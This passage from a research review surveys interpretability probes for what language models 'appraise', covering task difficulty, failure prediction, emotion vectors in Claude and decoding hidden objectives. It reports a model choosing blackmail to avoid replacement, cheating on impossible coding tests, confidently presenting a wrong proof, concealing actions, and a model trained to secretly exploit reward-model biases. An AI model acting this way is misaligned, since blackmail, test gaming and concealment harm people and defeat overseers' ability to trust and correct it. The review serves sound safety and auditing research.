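Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations for the trivia questions it answered correctly, subtracted the average for those it got wrong, and used the resulting direction to score new questions. They compared this method with a classifier trained on vectors from a separate text encoder. Both methods learned only from the trivia questions. The following table shows the range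 of AUCs across the six models. The AUC is again the probability that a question the model answers correctly scores higher than one it gets wrong.

| Test questions | Direction in the model | Text-encoder baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
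| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The baseline usually did better on trivia, but the model's own activations transferred better to other facts and simple sums. This suggests that the direction captures something about what that particular model knows. Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer, and those questions had particularly low scores.

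The direction did not transfer to word problems, where it did little better than chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that a model may represent success at recalling facts differently from success at mathematical reasoning. The direction worked on simple sums, so the problem seems to be reasoning over several steps rather than arithmetic. Directions trained on the smaller sets of questions were also mostly unrelated to one another, so some probably captured features of their own questions that happened to correlate with correct answers.

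Probes trained on reasoning tasks can do much better on similar tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for predicting from prompt length. The researchers had removed the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, so the probe could not simply have relied on it.

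### Human difficulty and the model's own

A problem can be hard for people but easy for a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of difficulty on problems from a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. They used the students' results to measure human difficulty and repeated attempts by each model to measure its success rate. Linear probes predicted human difficulty (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the models' own success rates (0.40 to 0.64).

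The gap grew when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. In the table below, the correlations are for the competition problems. Accuracy and AUC are for three other sets of mathematics problems, where the most common answer from five attempts counted as the model's answer.

| Reasoning effort | Correlation with human difficulty | Correlation with own success rate | Accuracy | AUC for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
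| Low | 0.84 | 0.58 | 86.6% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.50 | 91.4% | 0.70 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.40 | 92.0% | 0.64 |

The model also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. The length of its reasoning may therefore depend partly on human difficulty. The fall in the other correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents its own ability less well. With only five attempts per problem and a high success rate, many problems presumably had the same score, which left few differences for a probe to predict. A non-linear probe recovered some of the lost AUC (0.76 at high effort), although it predicted success rates less well than the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether probes trained on mathematics transfer to programming.

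An earlier study of 60 models, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), found correlations of up to 0.88 for difficulty based on people's results and 0.58 for difficulty based on other language models' results. The two kinds of rating came from different sets of problems, which may explain part of the difference.

### Does a model give up when a problem seems harder?

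If perceived difficulty influences coping, changing it should change how long a model persists. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, seemed to respond to easy problems and others to hard ones. Weakening the "easy" heads and strengthening the "hard" ones raised the probe's difficulty estimate. It also shortened the model's answers to the easiest problems from an average of 809 tokens to 692, which the researchers interpret as giving up early.

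Their own follow-up tests make this doubtful. On Qwen, randomly chosen heads changed an independent probe's estimate more than the selected heads did, and making problems seem easier also shortened the answers by 108 tokens. On a Llama model, making problems seem harder lengthened the answers by 267 tokens.

Lugoloobi and Russell found that steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy" made it more accurate. But the unsteered model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, while the steered model wrote shorter answers that used code, so the improvement may come from a change in writing style rather than greater confidence.

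We also shouldn't expect difficulty to have a single effect on persistence. A student who finds a problem hard may work longer if more work would help, and move on if it wouldn't. The choice depends on control, which none of these experiments measured.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe can predict failure well across many tasks without detecting anything that goes wrong during a particular attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. An agent solved one nine times out of ten and the other once out of ten. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9 would predict failure well overall, but it could not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

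The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task and have the same score, so each pair counts as half right. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. Its AUC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although it ignores everything that happens during an attempt. If we compare only attempts at the same task, its AUC is 0.5.

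Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied the same comparison to real probes, using ten attempts by each of two models at 500 programming tasks. They trained linear probes on activations recorded after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. Within tasks, the average AUCs were 0.509 and 0.513, close to chance. For one model, the data ruled out an AUC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports results that look more promising. After a single round of TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, its probes predicted failure with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81. However, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that accurate prediction this early may reflect task difficulty. They also found that failures become easier to predict later in an attempt and for weaker models. When they used visible signs such as error messages, the AUC within tasks rose from 0.509 after one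 turn to 0.598 after ten. Whether activations from later turns would also do better remains an open question.

The same concern applies to the main tests of the value neurons, which also compared different problems. Coping potential has to change with events. For example, if the publishing server breaks down in one run but not in another, the model's estimate of what it can do should fall only in the first, whereas a probe for the difficulty of releasing programs would give the same reading in both.

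### Looking for a probe of control

No published probe appears to measure a language model's control over an outcome. The closest one predicts which actions are possible. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained versions of Gemma-2-9B to solve two kinds of planning puzzle, stacking blocks and delivering packages. They stopped each plan at a random point, added every conceivable next action in turn, and used linear probes to predict whether the rules allowed that action. The probes were almost perfect from the middle layers onwards.

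The models had trained on puzzles with 3 to 5 blocks, but their activations also distinguished possible actions from impossible ones on puzzles with 6 to 10. This was true even of some models that never reached the goal on the larger puzzles. A model can therefore represent its options separately from its chance of success.

But an action can be possible without being useful, such as picking up a block that has nothing to do with the goal. The researchers also supplied each action before reading the activations, so the results don't show that a model keeps track of its options while deciding what to do. The researchers didn't test whether the models used the information.

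Other probes measure something close to control:

- Arghal and colleagues decoded the moves an agent planned to make, but not the other moves open to it.
- *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a probe for how strongly an agent favours one action over the rest. Its readings had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the actual preference, but interventions on the same activations did not reliably produce the intended action. An agent may also be committed to an action because it has no alternative, or because one of many good options is clearly the best.
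- *Last Step Matters* (2026) finds that low confidence midway through a long task doesn't reliably predict failure, because agents often switch to a new line of search. An agent can doubt its current route and still have others.

An emotion vector for "desperate" might partly reflect low control, but it would also reflect how bad the situation is. None of these probes measures adjustment.

Research on robots suggests how to build a probe for control. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes linear probes that each predict the physical result of one sequence of movements the robot might make. Subtracting the prediction for standing still from the prediction for the best movement would give a measure of control. The candidate actions should be affordances, which *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) defines as actions that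 can achieve their purpose. For example, picking up a block is an affordance only when the robot's hand is near the block.

Testing this in a language model would need two scenarios that keep the chance of success constant while varying the assistant's control over it. In the first, a scheduled job will probably publish the program whatever the assistant does. In the second, publication is equally likely but depends on the assistant repairing a fault. A probe for the chance of success should give the same reading in both, and a probe for control should give a higher reading in the second.

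### Indifference or confidence

Coping potential reveals little about a goal by itself. A skilled programmer has a great deal of control over a program whether they want to repair it or sabotage it. Coping potential is mainly useful for interpreting relevance and congruence, because a weak reaction to an obstacle can mean either that the agent doesn't care or that it expects to cope.

Suppose an agent's reaction to an event equals the importance of its goal multiplied by the change in its chance of success. When the publishing server breaks down, a probe gives a reading of −1. At least two explanations fit:

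| Explanation | Importance | Chance before | Chance after | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release matters a lot, and the agent knows of a backup server | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −1 |
| The release matters little, and the agent knows of no backup | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 |

The researchers could tell the agent that no backup server exists. If its chance of success then falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its reaction should be −7. If it already knew this, it should hardly react.

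A probe that tracked the agent's chance of success during the task could distinguish the two explanations without this intervention. But it would not show why the agent was confident, and the reason affects what the agent does next. An assistant that can switch to a backup server will probably do so. One that expects a technician to repair the server may wait, but so may one that doesn't care about the release. If the technician cancels, the assistant that wants the release should start looking for another way to get it out, while the indifferent one should continue to do nothing.

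## Whose appraisal is being read? Characters, users and the assistant

Suppose a user tells an assistant that the publishing server has broken down an hour before a release. A probe of the assistant's activations detects an appraisal of the breakdown as important, unfavourable and hard to fix. The user probably appraises it that way, and the assistant may too, since its job is to help with the release. If the message is a scene from a novel, the appraisal may be a character's. The appraisal may also be nobody's, because a model can represent a breakdown as the kind of thing people dread without attributing the dread to anyone.

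Language models learn to predict human writing, and representing other people's appraisals helps with this. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, give the example of two sentences, "the tyrant passed away" and "my dog passed away". Both report a death, but readers expect relief from one writer and sadness from the other. To predict what each writer will say next, a model needs some representation of how the death bears on what that writer wants. A probe could therefore find accurate appraisals throughout a model's activations and still reveal nothing about the model's own goals.

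### Appraisals of strangers' lives

Troiano and colleagues asked people to describe an event that had made them feel a particular emotion and to rate how they had appraised it. Other people then read some of the descriptions and tried to reconstruct the ratings. Text classifiers recovered the emotions and appraisals about as well as these readers did, so we should expect a probe to succeed on the same descriptions.

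In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used this collection to study how models infer emotions. They report 6,800 descriptions with ratings on 23 appraisal variables, although Troiano and colleagues count 6,600 and 21. One writer had baked a delicious strawberry cobbler and felt proud, and rated the event 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency (someone else's responsibility for the event). Another had faced a housemate with a knife and felt afraid, and rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

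Ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters chose each writer's emotion from a list of 13. They were right in roughly 40% of cases or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for guessing. Tak and colleagues analysed only the descriptions for which a model agreed with the writer, at least 2,700 per model. This is sensible for studying how a model reaches a correct answer, but it excludes many cases in which the writer's reaction was unusual.

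The researchers studied appraisals mainly in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. They trained a separate linear probe for each appraisal at each layer. The probes improved up to about layer 10 and then levelled off.

The directions of these probes overlap, since pleasant events differ from unpleasant ones in many other ways. Before steering with one appraisal, Tak and colleagues removed the part of its direction that the other appraisals' directions could account for. For example, if the direction for pleasantness is (3, 4) and the only other direction is (1, 0), this removes (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). They then scaled the remainder to a length of 1 and steered with it at various strengths.

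At layer 9, the changes in Llama's answers fitted appraisal theory well:

| Change to the activations | Emotions Llama named more often |
|---|---|
| More pleasantness | joy and pride |
| Less pleasantness | sadness, guilt and anger |
| More other-agency | anger |
| Less other-agency | guilt |
| More pleasantness, less other-agency | pride, while joy disappeared |
| Less pleasantness, less other-agency | guilt and fear, while anger disappeared |

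The same changes in early layers produced shifts that didn't fit the theory, and in late layers they had little effect. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only correlate with emotions inside the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals rather than the reverse.

The writers had rated all three core variables, under the names goal-relatedness, goal support and own control. But Tak and colleagues report interventions only on pleasantness, other-agency and predictability, so they didn't test the causal role of goal relevance, goal congruence or coping potential. Of these three interventions, the one on pleasantness comes closest to testing goal congruence, since the two usually rise and fall together. Removing their overlap would leave only the part on which they differ. Researchers would need events that separate the two to find out what that part represents, such as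 a delightful visit that interrupts urgent work.

Models' answers provide some evidence about relevance and congruence. *CAREBench* (2026) altered appraisals and recorded how models' emotion predictions changed. Most models responded as the theory predicts, and relevance and congruence had the strongest effects on which emotion they chose. However, the experiment didn't examine activations.

More importantly, all these appraisals concern the people in the descriptions. Tak and colleagues asked Llama which emotion someone else felt, and steering changed its answer about that person, whose situation did not affect Llama. The directions for pleasantness and other-agency would help us infer Llama's own goals only if Llama also used them to evaluate events that affect it.

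### Asking a model about itself

One response is to ask models for their own appraisals. Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, argue that judging how another person would react invites stereotypes about that person. They wrote 308 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions and asked seven models to appraise each one as if it were happening to them, using 16 variables that included pleasantness, obstacles and control.

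The answers were broadly like people's. In four models, the main dimension of variation was mostly pleasantness and enjoyment, as in human ratings. In DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT o4-mini, it was effort and obstacles instead. Across the models, unfairness best predicted anger, and the effort a situation would demand best predicted fear.

But changing the question from "they" to "you" doesn't establish whose appraisal the answer describes. The scenarios come from human daily life, so a model has to imagine being a person to answer. It may then report how a typical person would react, with the same stereotypes as before. Its written answers also might not match the evaluations that guide it during a task.

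### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied activations in a model that was acting as an assistant, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They extracted an emotion vector, a direction in activation space associated with an emotion concept, for each of 171 words such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate":

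1. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion.
2. The researchers ran Claude on the stories and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from each emotion's average.
4. They removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, because these could affect the readings for reasons unrelated to emotion.

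The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In a prompt where a user reports taking a painkiller, changing the dose from a safe number to a dangerous one raises the "afraid" reading and lowers the "calm" reading. In a variation, the user says they feel great after taking 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. In the later layers, the "terrified" reading rises while Claude is still processing the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this reading as the model's assessment of the situation, an appraisal that doesn't match the user's own feelings.

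*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the extraction on two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and found similar vectors. In both, the main dimension along which the vectors differ correlated with human ratings of how positive each emotion is, at up to 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation with arousal, or emotional intensity, reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but no more than about 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. The researchers didn't test steering. This kind of structure is weak evidence that a model evaluates anything for itself, and Sofroniew and colleagues expect that even a simple text encoder would show it.

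### The user's feelings and the assistant's reply

The stories used to extract the vectors all describe characters, so it isn't obvious that the vectors should apply to the assistant. To separate the assistant from the user, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that should produce different emotions in the two. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. They read the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the last token before the reply.

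The readings at the end of the user's message and those just before the reply had a correlation of only 0.11. The "loving" reading rose before the reply in every scenario, whatever the user felt. The researchers then let Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. The readings just before the reply predicted its emotions with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the earlier readings. If all three correlations came from the same readings, the two positions together would predict the reply's emotions almost perfectly, so the researchers probably calculated them over different selections of emotions. Eight messages are a small sample, but Claude clearly doesn't just copy the user's emotion into its reply.

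*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a similar difference in Llama-3.2-3B. A probe identified the user's emotion with 63.6% accuracy, but in 77% of examples the target emotion was weaker in the reply than in the user's message. The largest drops were for angry and furious users, so a model can represent a user's anger without replying angrily.

In Claude, the same vectors serve for both speakers, so telling the speakers apart depends on where the researchers take the reading. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors' content as local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase. When Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's afterwards. The researchers found no persistent activity that tracks the assistant's emotional state, although the model can track it indirectly by attending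 to earlier tokens.

A reading taken just before a reply may therefore reflect the tone the assistant is about to adopt. A doctor who is alarmed by a patient's test results can still speak calmly to the patient. Likewise, a high "calm" reading before a soothing reply doesn't show that the assistant appraises the situation as harmless. Readings also depend on the audience. According to the post *fable and mythos model welfare*, a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had higher readings for joy and tranquillity and lower readings for sadness and fear when the prompt introduced the questioner as a member of Anthropic's model welfare team.

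### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

Steering gives better evidence that the vectors affect what the assistant does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

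The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and read the vectors while it processed the description. Readings for "blissful" correlated with the activities' preference scores at 0.71, and readings for "hostile" at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, the better a vector's readings predicted preference, the more steering with it changed preference (r = 0.85).

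These results resemble those for Gilg and colleagues' preference vector, but the emotion vectors came from stories rather than from the model's choices. The results suggest that Claude reuses concepts it applies to characters when it chooses for itself. The steering could also have made the activity seem happier for whoever was involved, making it more attractive without changing what Claude wants.

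Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes an experiment in which an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Activation of the "desperate" vector first rose when Claude read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again when Claude, as Alex, noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, so the same vector applied first to the executive and then to Alex.

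Without steering, Claude chose blackmail in 22% of cases. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, while steering the other way reduced it to 0%. Moderate steering towards "anger" also increased blackmail, but strong steering made Alex reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail too.

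In the other experiment, Claude had to write programs that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could. The "desperate" reading rose after each failed attempt, peaked when Claude considered cheating, and fell when a shortcut passed the tests. Steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more often, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less.

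### Is "desperate" a bundle of appraisals?

A desperate person has a lot at stake (high relevance), sees things going badly (low congruence) and has few options left (low coping potential). Alex's situation fits all three, since Alex faces replacement within minutes and can do little to prevent it by legitimate means. If the "desperate" vector combined these three appraisals, a researcher could learn about all of them from a single reading.

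No published experiment appears to have tested this. The stories used to extract the vector contain desperate characters in desperate situations, so the vector may reflect frantic behaviour, urgency or the word itself. Fear and sadness also combine an obstructed goal with little power, and a test would have to distinguish desperation from them. Researchers could vary each appraisal separately in the release example:

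| Event | Relevance | Congruence | Coping potential | Predicted "desperate" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server breaks down and there is no backup | high | low | low | high |
| The server breaks down but a backup is ready | high | low | high | low |
| A server the assistant doesn't need breaks down and it can't repair it | low | neutral | low | low |
| A scheduled job outside the assistant's control publishes the program early | high | high | low | low |

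If the reading were equally high in the first two rows, it would not depend on coping potential. The researchers could also train probes for the three appraisals on other material and check how well their readings together predict "desperate". Even a good prediction would show only a correlation, so they would also need to test whether steering with the three appraisal directions produces some of the behaviour that steering with "desperate" does.

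With a set of appraisals, we still would not know the goal. Alex might be desperate to survive or to finish its work for the company. Claude might also be writing what a cornered character in a thriller would do, and have no goal of its own in the situation.

Changes in the reading are more informative than its level. In the programming tasks, the reading fell when the shortcut passed the tests, even though the program still didn't solve the general problem. This drop fits the goal of passing the tests better than the goal of writing a correct program, provided Claude knew the shortcut wasn't a real solution.

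### Desperation in a system card

In 2026, Anthropic used emotion vectors in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) In one test, Mythos Preview had to prove an inequality that could not be proved. The "desperate" reading rose as its attempts failed, fell when it settled for proving a trivial case, and rose again when it briefly doubted that this would work. At the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented a wrong proof.

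These last readings have at least two explanations. The model's goal may have been a correct proof, which it believed it had, or only something that looked like a proof. Researchers could distinguish these by telling the model privately that its proof is wrong but that the user will accept it. Satisfaction should fall if the goal is a correct proof, and hardly change if the goal is acceptance.

In another test, a tool the model needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, while the "desperate" reading rose gradually. Nobody else in the transcript was failing at anything, so the readings are unlikely to describe another character. But the model wrote comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate", so some of the later readings may reflect these words rather than a fresh evaluation of the task.

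The card's results on preferences show how easily a researcher could attribute an emotion to the wrong party. Anthropic measured four models' preferences over 3,600 tasks and read the emotion vectors just before each reply. In every model, arousal readings were higher for preferred tasks, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43. The correlations between preference and how positive the emotions were ranged from −0.14 to 0.22, so the models didn't consistently represent positive feelings about the tasks they preferred.

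When the researchers asked Mythos Preview which tasks it would be most helpful to complete, the emotion that best predicted its choices was "desperate" (r = 0.48). The simpler explanation is that desperate people need help, though we might conclude that the assistant seeks out hopeless situations if we took the reading as its own appraisal. One of the model's most preferred tasks came from a business owner who had missed a loan deadline while in hospital, and the reading may well reflect that person's desperation. Anthropic cautions that the emotion vectors apply to any character in the context, not specifically to the assistant.

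### Emotion concepts and emotional states

Goldenberg and Gross argue that Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotion concepts, not emotional states. In their view, emotions serve both to interpret situations flexibly and to reorganise how the whole system processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action while the danger lasts. They see no comparable reorganisation in Claude, whose emotion vectors influence what it writes as any other feature of the context would.

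They also find the consistency of the vectors suspicious. Brain-imaging studies have not found a reliable pattern of activity for each human emotion, and the same emotion can look different from one occasion to the next. A single, stable direction for fear therefore seems to them more like the meaning of the word "fear" than a flexible emotional process.

The point about consistency is the weaker part of the objection. Appraisal theory requires flexibility in which events cause fear, and a stable direction for fear is compatible with that. Claude shows some of this flexibility, since its "afraid" reading changes when only the dose in a message changes. Averaging over thousands of stories would also produce a direction even if the activations varied a good deal between them, because averaging keeps what the stories have in common.

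Whether an emotion changes how a model processes text is harder to judge. As Goldenberg and Gross note, a transformer performs the same sequence of operations on every token. But where it attends depends on its activations, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow its attention to a threat. Researchers could test this by steering with "afraid" and measuring whether, and for how long, later tokens attend more to threatening parts of the text. The Llama study found that words related to the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as other words, which shows that the model attends to emotional content but not that an emotion changes its attention.

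Sofroniew and colleagues already describe their vectors as representations of emotion concepts. They claim that these concepts influence the assistant's behaviour in ways that resemble the effects of human emotions, and the steering results support this. Inferring a goal doesn't require an emotion in Goldenberg and Gross's sense either. But Goldenberg and Gross's objection still matters when we ask whose appraisal is being read, because an emotion concept can apply to anyone. We can think about desperation while reading about a stranger, so an observer can't tell from the concept alone who is desperate.

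In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that the vectors may not represent emotions. Models may instead organise their activations around situations, such as an agent whose options are narrowing, and these situations correlate with emotion words because people use those words to describe them. One piece of evidence is that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it cheat more but did not always make its writing sound desperate, whereas steering it away from "calm" produced both cheating and outbursts in capital letters. Another is that in Mythos Preview, positive emotions increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, although desperation preceded cheating.

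A representation of an agent's narrowing options could still help in inferring its goals, because whether options are narrowing depends on what the agent is trying to do. Such a representation would be close to low coping potential. The greater danger is that emotion vectors miss something important. Peiris notes that Anthropic used other interpretability tools to examine the episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions, and reported no emotion readings for them. If the emotion vectors showed no change during those episodes while features for concealment were active, monitoring for desperation would fail to detect the episodes.

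### Tests of ownership

To find out whose appraisal a probe detects, researchers can vary the goals given to the user and the assistant. Suppose a test fails an hour before a release. In one version, the assistant has to release the program and the user has to find faults. In another, these goals are swapped. In the other two, the user and the assistant have the same goal. The description of the failed test is identical in all four.

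| Assistant's goal | User's goal | Reading if it is the assistant's | Reading if it is the user's | Reading if it is nobody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | unfavourable | unfavourable | unfavourable |
| Release | Find faults | unfavourable | favourable | unfavourable |
| Find faults | Release | favourable | unfavourable | unfavourable |
| Find faults | Find faults | favourable | favourable | unfavourable |

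Suppose the readings from top to bottom are −0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. They average −0.65 when the assistant has to release the program and 0.25 when it has to find faults, a difference of 0.9. Grouped by the user's goal instead, they average −0.35 and −0.05, a difference of 0.3. The signal would then depend mostly on the assistant's goal and partly on the user's.

The researchers should take readings at several points, since a signal may follow the user's goal during the user's message and the assistant's goal later. They also need a version of the prompt that changes only a third person's goal, such as a colleague's. A signal that responds as strongly to the colleague's goal as to the user's or the assistant's would be detecting any goal in the text.

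If the user's goal still affects the reading, the result is ambiguous. The assistant may only be representing the user's disappointment, or it may want the user to succeed and so appraise the failure as its own setback. To tell these apart, researchers could give the assistant a chance to help the user when helping would interfere with its own task. If the reading predicts when the assistant helps, the user's setback probably matters to the assistant. If the reading predicts only what the assistant says about the user's feelings, it more likely describes the user.

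Steering allows a more direct experiment. After the failed test, the model has to predict what the user will do next and choose its own next action. The researchers push the activations towards "unfavourable" before each step. A direction specific to the assistant's appraisals should change only the model's choice, and one specific to the user's appraisals should change only its prediction. A general concept such as desperation might change both, making the model expect desperate behaviour from the user and behave desperately itself. This comparison is important because Demircan and colleagues found signals in Llama that tracked the prediction errors of an agent it was only watching.

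The blackmail experiment could serve as another test. Claude is playing Alex in it, so the steering results don't show whether the desperation is Claude's or only Alex's. Researchers could present the same emails and deadline as part of a story Claude is writing about Alex, and ask Claude to continue the story. If the readings and the rate of blackmail were the same as when Claude acts as Alex directly, the appraisal would seem to belong to the character, and Claude might appraise the same replacement quite differently in another role.

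## Testing the method on models whose goals are known

Suppose a researcher reads a programming assistant's appraisals and concludes that its goal is a high score from its grader, the automatic process that marks its work. With an ordinary language model, the researcher can't check this conclusion, because nobody knows for certain what goal the model acquired in training, or whether it acquired one. Researchers can check such conclusions with a known-goal model. One group trains the model to pursue a goal they have chosen, and a second group tries to discover the goal and then compares its answer with the chosen one.

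Nobody appears to have tested whether appraisals reveal a model's goals when those goals are already known. Researchers have looked for trained-in goals by other methods, including decoding them from activations. Their results suggest a design for a test of appraisals and baselines the method would have to beat.

### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, and to hide this. A reward model is a grader that developers train to imitate human ratings, and it can have biases that people don't share. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of training for a version based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The model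 first read synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without admitting it.

The other five biases help show whether such a model has learned an objective or only a set of habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and found that it also exploited biases it had read about but never practised. This happened when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, but not when it only imitated the better ones. However, a model that had learned to act out whatever the documents describe would pass the same test, because the documents also describe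 the unpractised biases.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The tools in the original study included sparse autoencoders trained on data containing the synthetic documents, and prompts that took the model out of its role as an assistant. Something about reward-model biases was revealed in 1.2% of samples when the model had to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it had to complete a passage about an assistant that was behaving strangely.

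AI auditors have since attempted the same task. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools succeeded 13% of the time. Single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The most important tools were interpretability and training-data search.

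### Decoding the objective from activations

An auditor who can search the training data may find the documents that spell out the objective. A goal that a model acquires by accident has no such documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether an auditor with a natural language autoencoder could identify the objective without the training data. The autoencoder consists of two language models. One turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

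The researchers trained the autoencoder on generic text and gave it to an AI auditor that could otherwise only talk to the model. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found autoencoder explanations describing this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder, also trained on generic text, revealed individual habits such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

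This is the closest anyone has come to reading a hidden lasting objective from activations. But both halves of the autoencoder began as copies of the audited model, so the fictitious paper may have come from their own weights rather than the activations. The explanations also contain false details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the training doesn't penalise a false claim if the reconstruction stays the same. Longer training may not solve this, since Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that it can lower scores on some auditing tests.

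The auditor won by showing that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases. Someone who studies reward models can know about the same biases without wanting to exploit them. An appraisal probe could add evidence about the model's goals by testing whether the model evaluates a low score for a good answer as a setback.

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test a decoded belief. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the autoencoder's explanations. The researchers then edited the explanations to describe a penalty for even numbers, converted the edit into a steering vector, and applied it. Claude became much more likely to give the odd number the user wanted. Because the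 prompt stated what was rewarded, the result doesn't establish that Claude seeks reward in general.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) decoded more immediate goals. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of programming tasks and found 122 attention heads whose combined output encoded the next task. Given only this output from three tokens before it began writing the relevant code, the model described the task correctly about 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task there.

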